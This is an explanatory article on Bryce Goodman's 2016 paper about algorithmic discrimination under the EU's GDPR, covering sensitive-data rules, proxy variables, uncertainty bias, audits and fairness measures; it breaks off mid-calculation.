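# Bryce Goodman's 2016 paper on algorithmic discrimination and EU data protection law

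## The law and the research on fairness before the paper, to 2016

Bryce Goodman, then a research associate at the Oxford Internet Institute, presented the paper *A Step Towards Accountable Algorithms? Algorithmic Discrimination and the European Union General Data Protection* on 8 December 2016 at a symposium of NIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference, in Barcelona. The European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that April, to apply from May 2018. Banks, insurers and employers were already using programs that learn from past cases how to judge new ones. Such programs can put people at a disadvantage because of their ethnic origin, religion or health. Goodman asked whether the GDPR's rules on sensitive data and profiling could prevent this.

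### The symposium and Goodman's other texts of 2016

Adrian Weller, Thomas D. Grant, Conrad McDonnell and Jatinder Singh organised the symposium. Its page on the website of NeurIPS (the conference's present name), *Machine Learning and the Law*, lists privacy, liability, transparency and fairness as the themes. The organisers wanted to tell machine-learning researchers about current and coming legislation, such as the GDPR, and to bring them together with lawyers so that both could help make better policy. They pointed to algorithms that approve bank loans, drive cars and predict whether a prisoner will offend again after release. The GDPR mostly doesn't apply to that last use, because a separate directive covers the work of police and prisons.

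NIPS's call for papers (2016) invited technical work, legal work and "careful thought pieces" of up to six pages, with some flexibility. Submissions were due on 3 November and decisions on 18 November, so the venue suited short arguments more than full legal analysis. Most people at the conference had come for other topics, and the programme, NIPS's *Symposia*, lists two other symposia at the same hours, on deep learning and on recurrent neural networks. The law still had some presence, since the law firm Clifford Chance was a sponsor alongside two research centres, according to *NIPS 2016* (2016), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

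Goodman came to the subject as a master's student at the Oxford Internet Institute, whose profile page *Bryce Goodman* dates his course from October 2015 to September 2016. His thesis, *Big Data's Crooked Timbers*, was on algorithmic discrimination and the GDPR, and he wrote about the same problem several more times that year. *Computer Says No: Economic Models of (Algorithmic) Discrimination* covered the economics of the problem and developed "uncertainty bias", his term for the disadvantage of groups about which a model has little data. He then wrote a summary of the law for machine-learning researchers with the Oxford statistician Seth Flaxman, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016). The article discussed discrimination first and explanation second, though it became known for its discussion of explanation.

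The longest treatment in a law journal is Goodman (2016), *Discrimination, Data Sanitisation and Auditing in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation* (*European Data Protection Law Review* 2(4): 493–506). According to its abstract, it connects algorithmic discrimination with the economic literature, examines how well the GDPR's approach works, and gives algorithm audits an important role in addressing the gaps. The account of Goodman's argument below draws on the article with Flaxman and this abstract. The symposium paper may have put some points differently.

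### Profiling, sensitive data and automated decisions in the GDPR

The argument needs three articles of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) and one paragraph of its preamble.

Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or performance at work. Credit scoring and software that ranks job applicants both fit this definition. Goodman and Flaxman add that profiling is in a sense "inherently discriminatory", since it puts people into groups and makes decisions about them as members of those groups. This is discrimination in the statistical sense, which leaves open the legal question of which groupings are forbidden.

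Article 9 of the GDPR lists special categories of personal data, or sensitive data for short. It covers data "revealing" someone's race or ethnicity, political views, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The article bans processing any of this data, with exceptions, the first of which is explicit consent. An organisation can often justify using ordinary personal data by its own legitimate interests. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) point out in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* that it cannot do this for sensitive data, so it will usually have to ask for consent.

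Article 9 does not list income or wealth. Goodman and Flaxman mistakenly give "finances" as an example of an Article 9 category, which matters a little because lending is their main illustration. The word "revealing" is a harder problem, because a postcode can reveal ethnic origin to some extent. Goodman's argument splits into two cases, depending on whether the rule covers only the listed categories or also such proxies (variables correlated with those categories).

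Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This could cover a bank's website turning down a loan application that no employee has looked at. Goodman and Flaxman read the paragraph as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right. The previous law had the same ambiguity. Some member states treated its version as a ban, others as a right to challenge the decision and have a human look at it. Article 22 also leaves open how much an employee would have to do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

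Paragraph 2 sets out three exceptions. The bank may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, paragraph 3 requires it to provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision.

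Paragraph 4 bears on discrimination. Even under an exception, the decision may not be based on the special categories of data in Article 9 unless the person explicitly consents to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards. So a bank that relies on the contract exception cannot use an applicant's medical history in its model on that ground alone. Goodman and Flaxman stress that this is an extra constraint. It applies even to data that the bank obtained lawfully.

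Article 22 does not mention discrimination, but Recital 71, a paragraph in the preamble, does. Under the text reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, a controller (the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed) should take measures to prevent "discriminatory effects on natural persons" on the basis of ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, health and most of the other Article 9 grounds. Recitals explain a law's purpose, and courts use them to interpret its articles, but they do not create obligations on their own. Goodman and Flaxman acknowledge this, but in the same sentence they write that the recital "explicitly requires" the measures, which is too strong for a non-binding "should".

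Their paraphrase is also narrower than the recital, because it covers only discrimination from profiling that uses sensitive data. The recital refers to effects on people and doesn't require that the model used sensitive data. It would seem to cover a lender that used only postcodes but still turned away most applicants of one ethnic group. This gives some support to a broad reading of the GDPR's aims, though the recital is not legally binding.

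### What changed from the 1995 Directive

The Data Protection Directive of 1995 already had a list of sensitive data and an article on automated decisions, though lawyers hardly noticed the article and almost never litigated it. The GDPR added genetic and biometric data to the list and made clear that data about sex life includes sexual orientation.

The bigger changes were in the force of the law. A directive tells member states what to achieve and leaves them to pass their own legislation. The European Union conceded in the GDPR's preamble that this had produced fragmentation and legal uncertainty. It therefore chose a regulation, which is "directly applicable in all Member States" under the GDPR's closing clause. Goodman and Flaxman conclude that the GDPR "simply is the law" in each country. This is correct about its legal status but slightly oversimplifies its content, because the GDPR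 lets member states make their own more specific rules on some matters, including sensitive data. National law can also authorise automated decisions under Article 22.

The Directive set no maximum fine and left penalties to each country. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, fines for breaching Article 9 or Article 22 can reach 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest technology companies, that could be billions of euros. The law also applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. In a later version of their article, Goodman and Flaxman add that the GDPR gives people new means of redress. They can complain to the authority where they live or work, claim compensation for non-material damage, and have a non-profit body act for them. This last right may matter more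 than it seems to, because a rejected loan applicant would rarely sue a bank alone.

### The gap between data protection and equality law

Strong enforcement helps only with what the rules cover. Veale and colleagues wrote that data protection "is not an anti-discrimination law" and compared the Article 9 list with the characteristics in the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010. Unlike the Act, the list omits age, sex and marital status, and includes political opinions, trade-union membership and a wider range of health data. A comparison with the EU's equality directives of 2000 to 2006 gives much the same result.

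| Characteristic | On the Article 9 list? | Covered by the EU equality directives? |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, at work and in goods and services |
| Sex | No | Yes, at work and in goods and services |
| Age | No | Yes, at work |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes, at work |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes, at work |
| Disability | Yes, as health data | Yes, at work |
| Political opinions | Yes | No |
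| Trade-union membership | Yes | No |

The mismatch arises because the two laws have different purposes. Article 9 protects facts that people may have reason to keep private, and most people's sex and approximate age are no secret. Including sex in a hiring model therefore does not by itself bring the model under Article 9 or Article 22(4). That leaves the matter to equality law, which can address it. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers use actuarial statistics to charge men and women different premiums. Goodman and Flaxman trace the right to non-discrimination to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its treaties and the European Convention on Human Rights. They do not discuss the directives, which contain the detailed rules for employers and sellers, so their verdict on the GDPR covers only part of the law that a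 victim could use.

The directives distinguish two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. The law permits it only under narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Neither form requires an intention to discriminate.

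The Court of Justice's 2015 decision in *CHEZ*, a Bulgarian case, shows how direct and indirect discrimination relate. To stop tampering, an electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a district where mostly Roma people lived, which left them out of reach and hard to read. Elsewhere it mounted them at under two metres. The company set the height by neighbourhood. The Court held that this could be direct discrimination if the reason for the practice was the ethnic origin of most residents. Otherwise, it could be indirect discrimination unless the company justified it.

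A statistical model will more often raise the issue of indirect discrimination than direct discrimination. Its score looks like a neutral criterion, so the legal question is whether using it disadvantages one group and whether the user of the model can justify that. The obvious defence is that the model predicts accurately, but the strength of that defence depends on what the model learned to predict.

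### How a model learns to discriminate

Goodman and Flaxman relied on two American scholars, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, for their account of how algorithms come to discriminate. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst reject the claim that data mining removes human bias from decisions, because "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with". If a firm trains a model on its own past hiring, and its managers used to turn down good candidates from a minority, the model learns to do so too. Routine testing will not catch the problem, because the past decisions serve as the ground truth, so a model that repeats them looks like a good one (Barocas, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, lecture slides, 2019). Correcting the record is difficult, because nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have done in a firm that treated them fairly. Data free of any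 manager's prejudice can still reflect inequality in society at large, and then the useful pattern that the model finds is an existing pattern of exclusion. None of this requires intent. Barocas and Selbst were writing about American law, where disparate treatment and disparate impact correspond roughly to direct and indirect discrimination, but the mechanism is the same anywhere. Goodman and Flaxman conclude that if discrimination is present in the training data, "by design an accurate classifier will reproduce" it.

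## Why removing sensitive data does not prevent discrimination, 2016

Goodman (2016), in *Discrimination, Data Sanitisation and Auditing*, discusses data sanitisation as a remedy for models that pick up discrimination from their training data. It means removing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, and perhaps anything correlated with them, before training or using a model.

The GDPR appears to require removing sensitive data. Article 22(4) forbids most automated decisions based on the Article 9 categories, and Goodman and Flaxman read Recital 71 as covering only discrimination that comes from processing such data. On their account, the scope of the protection depends on what "sensitive data" means. They argue that a minimal interpretation makes the protection "ineffective" and a maximal one makes it "infeasible".

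### The minimal reading

On the minimal reading, the rule applies only when an algorithm directly uses explicitly sensitive data. A lender can comply by deleting the column for ethnic origin. But if people of different origins tend to live in different places, a model that uses addresses will in effect still use origin.

In a hypothetical case, a lender has 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. The lender does not know which group each applicant belongs to, but it knows where they live and refuses everyone in district 2.

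| | District 1 (approved) | District 2 (refused) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Group B | 100 | 400 | 20% |

Members of group B are a quarter as likely to get a loan as members of the other group, although the lender never recorded anyone's group. The lender may not know this, because nobody can calculate each group's approval rate from its files.

Other proxies are much less obvious than an address. Goodman and Flaxman cite Deloitte consultants who told a conference of actuaries that they could use thousands of outside data sources, such as shopping history, to predict a life insurance applicant's health about as accurately as a medical exam. Deloitte had an interest in making this claim, but if it was even roughly right, an insurer could delete every medical record and still select customers by health, an Article 9 category.

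In *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020), Ruf and Detyniecki, two researchers at the insurer AXA, imagine a system that reads CVs and proposes starting salaries, trained on data from a time when women earned less. Deleting the applicant's gender still leaves clues to it, such as hobbies and, in some languages, the grammatical gender of nouns and adjectives. In a country with compulsory military service for men, the age at which someone started university is also a clue.

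"Ineffective" is a little strong. The minimal reading stops a bank from marking people down because of a recorded diagnosis. If both groups in the example had been split evenly between the two districts, refusing district 2 would have turned away half of each group. Deletion fails to the extent that the remaining variables reveal the deleted one, and in detailed personal data they often reveal much of it.

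### The maximal reading

Under the maximal reading, "sensitive data" also includes every variable correlated with a listed category. The lender would have to delete the district as well, and the gap between the groups would close. Goodman and Flaxman object that deleting all such variables could make the model nearly useless. They quote the computer scientists Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, who observed in 2010 that a postcode can reveal race and still "give useful, non-discriminatory information on loan defaulting".

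Suppose that 95% of the applicants in district 1 would repay and 80% of those in district 2, regardless of group. If the lender lends only in district 1, it makes 500 loans and has 25 defaults. If it must ignore the district and knows nothing else about the applicants, it can only lend to everyone or to no one. Lending to everyone brings 125 defaults on 1,000 loans, which raises the default rate from 5% to 12.5%. But lending only in district 1 turns away 320 members of group B who would have repaid. Deleting the district from the data is a crude way to address this harm, because the lender also loses useful information about repayment.

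Proxies can also be hard to find. In the example, the correlation between district and group is 0.6, which any analyst would notice. Goodman and Flaxman are more worried about weak links, such as one between IP address and race, and they think that finding and excluding every such link in a large dataset "may be impossible". Weak links matter because many of them combined can predict group accurately. Guessing someone's group from the district alone is right 80% of the time. If 101 variables each point to the right group only 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time, even though each has a correlation of just 0.1 with group. A rule that banned only strong proxies would exclude the district but allow all 101 of these variables.

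Taken literally, the maximal reading would also become stricter as datasets grew, because almost every variable in a large enough sample has some measurable correlation with ethnic origin or health. A controller needs data on people's ethnic origin to measure its correlation with other variables, so one that has deleted that data cannot directly search for proxies. Goodman and Flaxman add that companies may not want to give up their best predictors. Web-browsing patterns, for example, work very well in recommendation systems and are correlated with sensitive categories.

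They mistakenly list "finances" among the Article 9 categories, but correcting this doesn't remove the dilemma. If finances were sensitive data, even the minimal reading would stop a lender from basing automatic decisions on an applicant's income without explicit consent or a special law, a severe restriction on credit scoring that the GDPR doesn't contain. On the maximal reading the mistake hardly matters, because income is often correlated with ethnic origin and health and would have to be removed anyway.

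### Taste, averages and risk

A model can carry old discrimination forward through proxies. Goodman and Flaxman also describe how a group can be disadvantaged even when the data contain no prejudice and its members are as likely to repay a loan as anyone else. This idea comes from the economics of discrimination.

Gary Becker starts from prejudice in his 1957 book on discrimination. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's summary (*Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*, 2021), some employers have a "taste" for discrimination and willingly give up profit to indulge it. Hiding each applicant's group from such an employer is a sensible remedy, as long as he can't guess it. An algorithm has no such taste, but it can copy the decisions of people who had it.

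Theories of statistical discrimination do without the prejudice. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe a decision-maker who cannot observe what matters, such as a worker's productivity, and uses visible characteristics as a stand-in. In the standard model an employer wants to know a worker's true skill *q* but has only a test score *y*, which equals *q* plus a random error *u*. If skill and error both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of skill is

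E(q | y) = (1 − γ)α + γy, where γ = Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(u)].

Here α is the average skill in the worker's group and γ is the reliability of the test, between 0 and 1. The less reliable the test, the more the employer relies on the group average.

Edmund Phelps used this model in 1972 to describe two situations. In the first, one group has a lower average, so its members get lower estimates than people in the other group with the same scores. In the second, the averages are equal but the test is less reliable for one group, so that group's high scorers get lower estimates than equally high scorers in the other group, and its low scorers get higher ones than equally low scorers. These differences cancel out, so the two groups in the second situation earn the same on average.

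Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, showed that they stop cancelling out when the employer dislikes risk. They assumed a utility function of the form a − b·e^(−cq), under which extra skill brings less and less benefit and a bad hire hurts more than an equally good one helps. An employer with these preferences picks the worker with the highest value of

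E(q | y) − k·Var(q | y), where k = c/2.

The remaining variance, Var(q)(1 − γ), measures how uncertain the employer still is after seeing the score. Suppose that skill has an average of 100 and a variance of 100 in both groups, that the test's reliability γ is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and that k is 0.1. The remaining variance is then 20 for A and 50 for B. Two workers who both score 100, the average, have the same expected skill, but the employer values the one from A at 98 and the one from B at 95. Group B therefore earns less on average, although its members are just as skilled and the employer has nothing against them.

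Aigner and Cain doubted that risk aversion explained much of the discrimination in real labour markets. They put the pay gap between black and white Americans with the same schooling at perhaps 10 to 30%, which seemed too large for that. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire. Less risk-averse employers would compete for the underpaid workers and push up their wages, and a large wage discount would give someone a reason to develop a better test. The model also implies that among people with low scores, the group with the noisier test should earn more, but Aigner and Cain knew of no evidence for that.

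### Uncertainty bias

Goodman and Flaxman apply the idea to algorithms. Uncertainty bias, as they define it, requires a group with little data, which makes predictions about its members less certain, and an algorithm that favors more certain predictions. Past discrimination or poor access to technology can cause the shortage of data, but Goodman and Flaxman note that even a perfectly random sample contains few members of a small group.

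A simulation of lending illustrates how an algorithm can disadvantage a group that makes up a small share of the data. The simulation repeatedly generated artificial datasets of 500 people and varied the share who were non-white. Everyone had the same 95% chance of repaying. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, estimated each person's probability of repayment. The lender offered a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around that estimate was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population.

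It is possible to check this figure by hand. Logistic regression works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. A rate of 95% corresponds to ln 19 and the threshold of 90% to ln 9. For a group of *n* people, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 1/√(n × 0.95 × 0.05), or 1/√(0.0475n). The lower end of the interval clears the threshold when

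1.96/√(0.0475n) < ln 19 − ln 9 ≈ 0.747.

This requires *n* to be at least 145, or 29% of 500, which agrees with the simulation. The same formula gives the lower end of the interval for other shares, if exactly 95% of each group in the sample repaid.

| Minority share of 500 people | Lower end for the minority | Lower end for the majority | Loans for the minority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.2% | 92.6% | No |
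| 20% | 88.5% | 92.4% | No |
| 30% | 90.1% | 92.2% | Yes |
| 50% | 91.5% | 91.5% | Yes |

The 30% figure depends on the sample size. The lender needs about 145 people from the group, however many others are in the data, so in a sample of 5,000 a minority of 3% would be enough. The number needed also depends on the method, and falls to 73 with the simpler textbook interval, which works on the probability directly.

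Goodman and Flaxman cite Aigner and Cain for the link between confidence and risk aversion, but the two models involve different kinds of uncertainty. Aigner and Cain's employer is unsure about the individual worker, and data on more workers from the same group would help only if they led to a better test. In Goodman and Flaxman's simulation, every applicant is equally risky as an individual, and the lender is unsure only about the group's repayment rate. More data can resolve that uncertainty, which makes uncertainty bias easier to correct. But a bank has more reason to worry about misjudging a group's rate than about a single bad loan, because the error affects all its loans to that group.

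But a refused group may never supply the missing data. Suppose the 500 people include 100 from the minority, and the lender then makes 500 loans to the majority and records the results. The minority's share of the data falls from 20% to 10%. The data still cover only 100 minority borrowers, so the group's lower bound stays at 88.5% and the refusals continue. Goodman and Flaxman describe this as a problem of "active learning", a slightly odd term for it. In machine learning, the term usually refers to methods that choose which cases to learn from, often the most uncertain ones. A lender that did this would seek out minority borrowers, and 45 more loans to them would be enough to end the refusals in this example.

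They also write that purging variables from the dataset does not address uncertainty bias, but their own simulation doesn't show this. The model treats the two groups differently only because it has a variable for group. Data sanitisation works in this case, because without that variable the model would make one estimate from all 500 people, with a lower bound of 92.7%, and everyone would get a loan.

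Removing the group variable does not always prevent discrimination, because real models have other variables that can identify a small group. Suppose the simulation drops the group variable but keeps the district, and 60 of the 500 people live in a district where most residents belong to the minority. The model estimates that district's repayment rate from 60 cases. The lower bound is about 86%, so the lender refuses the whole district, including its few majority residents. Goodman and Flaxman make this point briefly when they mention combinations of occupation, location and consumption patterns, some of which will be very rare. Ten occupations, ten districts and ten spending patterns make 1,000 combinations. A model that estimated each one separately would need at least 145,000 people to have 145 in every combination, and far more if some were rare. Simpler models that add up the effects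 of each variable need less data, but their intervals are still wide for people with unusual characteristics.

Goodman and Flaxman mention oversampling minorities as one remedy, a practice sometimes used in public health research. To do this deliberately, a lender has to know who belongs to the minority, and sanitisation deletes that information.

### Judging outcomes instead of inputs

Both readings in the dilemma concern a model's inputs, but a court or regulator could look at its outputs instead. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) says that disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, first requires significantly different outcomes for a protected class, "regardless of how the outcomes came to be". In the district example, the gap between 80% and 20% would be the starting point, and the lender would then have to justify using the district. It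 might succeed if the district predicted repayment well and no variable that did less harm could replace it. On this middle reading, deleting the sensitive column wouldn't excuse the lender, but the lender wouldn't have to remove every variable correlated with ethnic origin.

This suits the GDPR's non-binding Recital 71, but Article 22(4) concerns what a decision is "based on", which points to inputs. The dilemma is therefore a fairly strong argument about Article 22(4) but a much weaker one about European law as a whole. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) treats non-discrimination law and data protection law as the two most relevant protections, and non-discrimination law already has a test based on outcomes. Goodman and Flaxman also think it "premature" to call measures like the GDPR's worthless, and they conclude that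 people need understandable explanations of algorithmic decisions.

The middle reading also has a problem, because nobody can compare approval rates between groups without knowing who is in each group. Ruf and Detyniecki, who are researchers at an insurer, therefore propose that organisations collect sensitive data to check their results and restrict access to it. They consider ignoring the groups a greater risk than the loss of privacy. Article 9 makes such collection difficult, so a rule meant to protect minorities can make it harder to find out whether they are being harmed.

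Correcting an unequal outcome is even harder. Suppose the lender in the example approves a share *x* of the applicants in district 1 and a share *z* in district 2. It then approves 0.8*x* + 0.2*z* of group A and 0.2*x* + 0.8*z* of group B. The two are equal only if *x* equals *z*, which means ignoring the district. To use the district and still have equal approval rates, the lender has to take account of the applicants' group. Indirect discrimination law allows unequal rates if they are justified, but a lender without a good justification would have to choose between ignoring the district and taking account of the group.

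Computer scientists were working on such corrections well before 2016. One example is the paper by Calders and Verwer that Goodman and Flaxman quote on postcodes. According to the abstract in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), it describes how to modify a simple classifier so that its decisions are independent of a sensitive attribute. One of its three methods trains a separate model for each group and then balances them. A bank that used this method with ethnic origin would be using sensitive data in its decisions, which Article 22(4) restricts.

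Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes the same conflict in antidiscrimination law, where decision-makers must disregard protected characteristics to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. He proposes altering the training data to look as they would have without the inequality. The model could then make decisions without a record of an applicant's group, though whoever prepared the training data would usually still need such records.

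## Audits as the route to accountability, 2016

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of a decision system for discrimination or other faults. Unlike data sanitisation, which controls a model's inputs, an audit can also cover its outputs. Goodman wanted such audits to help fill the gaps in the GDPR. In *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*, Casey (2018) quotes a passage on safety audits from Goodman's symposium paper. A process that passes still carries some risk, but the risk is "reduced to an acceptable level", which depends on the likelihood and severity of a failure.

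On this view, an auditor has to estimate how often and how badly a system disadvantages people because of their group, not just check whether the model uses a forbidden variable. A lender would have to meet a stricter standard than a shop that recommends shoes. Article 25 of the GDPR uses similar terms, requiring controllers to consider risks "of varying likelihood and severity" to people's rights.

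The comparison with safety is imperfect because people disagree about which gap between groups makes a lending model a failure, whereas engineers can usually agree on whether a bridge has failed. EU law on indirect discrimination sets no numerical threshold, so someone has to choose a measure and a threshold before a model can pass or fail.

Goodman and Flaxman were optimistic about what testing could achieve. They argued that for some kinds of algorithmic profiling it is possible to both identify and correct discrimination, and they contrasted this with human judgment. An auditor can run a model on the same application a thousand times, changing only the postcode, but a loan officer would quickly notice the repetition. They left open whether anyone would adopt these techniques.

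### Which parts of the GDPR could support an audit

The GDPR has no article on algorithm audits, but four of its provisions could support them.

| Provision | Who checks | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | The controller | Before high-risk processing, and again if the risk changes | The controller, and in some cases the regulator |
| Data protection by design (Article 25) | The controller | When choosing its methods and during processing | The controller, unless the regulator asks |
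| Certification (Article 42) | An accredited body or the regulator | When the controller applies, then at least every three years | The controller and the regulator; the public may see a seal |
| Investigation (Article 58) | The regulator | At any time | The regulator and the controller |

The European Union requires an impact assessment when a controller evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. As Casey points out, Article 35 lacks the word "solely", which appears in Article 22, so a bank cannot avoid the assessment by having an employee sign off each decision. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's "rights and freedoms" and set out measures against them. Discrimination seems to be one of those risks. But the article doesn't require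 the controller to compare outcomes between groups, and a few pages of general assurances might satisfy its wording.

The controller must consult the regulator if the assessment points to a high risk that the controller has not mitigated. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice. The controller has a reason to find little risk, because doing so avoids the consultation. It also has no duty to publish the assessment.

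Article 25 of the European Union's regulation applies from the time a company is designing its system and continues while the system runs. It requires "appropriate" technical and organisational measures, which could include testing the training data for bias. But the article lets the company take cost into account, and the example it gives of a principle to build in is data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than the purpose needs. A company could cite that principle to justify not collecting the data on ethnic origin that a bias test would require.

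Under EU law, outside certification bodies must show that they are independent and have no conflict of interest, and the controller must give them all the access they need. They must have expertise in data protection, though the text contains no mention of statistics or equality law. Certification is also voluntary, so a company that suspects that its model discriminates has little reason to apply.

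Only Article 58 lets an outsider examine a system against the controller's will. A regulator can demand information and access to personal data, carry out "data protection audits", and limit or ban the processing. But the regulator's task is to enforce the GDPR, not equality law.

Researchers and journalists have done much of the auditing so far, but none of these articles gives them a right to test a system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) describes their bias audits as a more established method than regulatory inspection, though a limited one. Whether the GDPR requires audits depends on what counts as an audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds "no settled understanding" of the term, which in law may mean either a company's self-assessment or a rigorous independent review. The GDPR often requires self-assessment, and it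 makes independent review possible without requiring it.

### Research on how to audit, 2014 to 2016

In 2014, Christian Sandvig and three colleagues proposed designs for outside audits, and Goodman and Flaxman cite their paper when discussing ways to identify discrimination. Sandvig's group started from studies in which social scientists send matched applicants to landlords or employers and compare the responses. They described five ways to audit a website: reading the code, surveying users, scraping results automatically, creating fake users ("sock puppets"), and recruiting real people to run the tests. Fake users are the most similar to matched applicants and allow the most control, but using them may break a site's terms of use. These tests can also miss discrimination through proxies. If two fake borrowers have the same address and differ only in ethnic origin, a lender that discriminates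 by address will treat them alike.

Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick published a measure in 2016 for auditors who can run the model themselves. Goodman and Flaxman call this line of research promising. The measure compares some quantity of interest, *Q*, before and after the auditor replaces one input with random values from the population:

influence of input *i* = *Q*(real data) − *Q*(data with input *i* randomised).

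The quantity can be the gap between two groups' approval rates. In the earlier district example, randomising the district reduces the gap from 60 percentage points to zero, so the district has an influence of 60 points. Sometimes changing one input has no effect because another is enough to produce the same result, as when either a high income or a large deposit qualifies someone for a loan. The method therefore also randomises sets of inputs and divides the joint effect among them with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out the gains of cooperation. The auditor doesn't need to read the code, but randomising inputs can create implausible combinations, such as a pensioner aged 19.

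Even a thorough test doesn't prove that the controller later uses the same model on everyone. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) address this problem in *Accountable Algorithms*, which Goodman and Flaxman do not cite. They think methods for governing human decisions work poorly for automated ones, and they doubt that transparency is enough, because source code can be hard to interpret even for experts and a controller may have good reasons to keep it secret. They propose instead that the controller publish a cryptographic commitment before making any decisions. This is a string of characters that hides the rule but fixes it in advance. With each decision, the controller supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that the outcome came from the committed rule, without revealing that rule. This guarantees consistency, but a consistent rule can still discriminate, so they also want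 designers to build fairness requirements into the system from the start.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a measure of fairness that an audit could use. They presented it at the main NIPS conference in the same week as Goodman's paper. It is not in Goodman and Flaxman's reference list either, though an earlier essay by Hardt is. Their "equality of opportunity" requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

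Here *A* is the person's group, *Y* = 1 means that the person would repay, and *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model approves the loan. People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups. The lender in the district example fails this test badly, approving 83% of the good borrowers in group A and 23% of those in group B. The measure allows unequal approval rates if one group repays less often, which fits the idea of a justified difference better than equal approval rates do. But a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Both sides of the equation also contain *A*, so checking it requires knowing each person's group.

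### Testing for discrimination requires sensitive data

The main difficulty for Goodman's proposal is that Article 9 restricts the data an audit needs. *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* notes that an organisation that wants to check its system for ethnic discrimination may not know its applicants' ethnicity. It could ask for explicit consent, but people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer, which would distort the result.

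An auditor could try to guess each person's group. Suppose two groups of equal size have approval rates of 70% and 50%, and guesses based on surnames are right 80% of the time. If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the people assigned to the first group will have an approval rate of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, and the others will have a rate of 54%. The auditor would therefore find a gap of 12 points when the true one is 20. Guessing from addresses can instead overstate the gap if the lender uses addresses too. In the district example, an auditor who guessed everyone's group from their district would find a gap of 100 points when the true one is 60.

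Small groups are hard to audit even with perfect records. If a lender approves 50 of 100 minority applicants and 240 of 400 others, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 11 points, so the auditor can't rule out chance. Uncertainty bias also arises from small samples, so audits are least conclusive for the people most exposed to it. Privacy protections can also make the data less detailed and less complete. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* uses simulated audits to examine how this affects the findings.

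Developers may need the same data to build a fair model. Speakers at Goodman's symposium made this point, according to an attendee's notes (gcr, 2017, *NIPS ML in the Law symposium 2016 notes*). The computer scientist Aaron Roth warned that the best simple model that ignores race could consistently misclassify the minority, even if its members were easier to classify than the majority. Test scores, for example, may mean something different in a group whose members pay for tutors. A model without data on group membership will mostly fit the majority.

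Indrė Žliobaitė and Bart Custers developed the argument in 2016, in a paper on why avoiding discrimination may require sensitive data. They used regression, which estimates how much each variable contributes to an outcome. Suppose that a firm has paid its staff according to this rule, in euros a month:

salary = 1,000 + 100 × years of education − 200 if the person belongs to the minority.

Half the staff belong to the minority. They have 12 years of education on average and the others have 14, with a standard deviation of 2 years in each group. If the firm deletes ethnic origin and fits a new model, education picks up part of the old penalty, because it is correlated with group. The estimated value of a year of education becomes

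100 + (−200) × Cov(education, minority) / Var(education) = 100 + (−200) × (−0.5/5) = 120.

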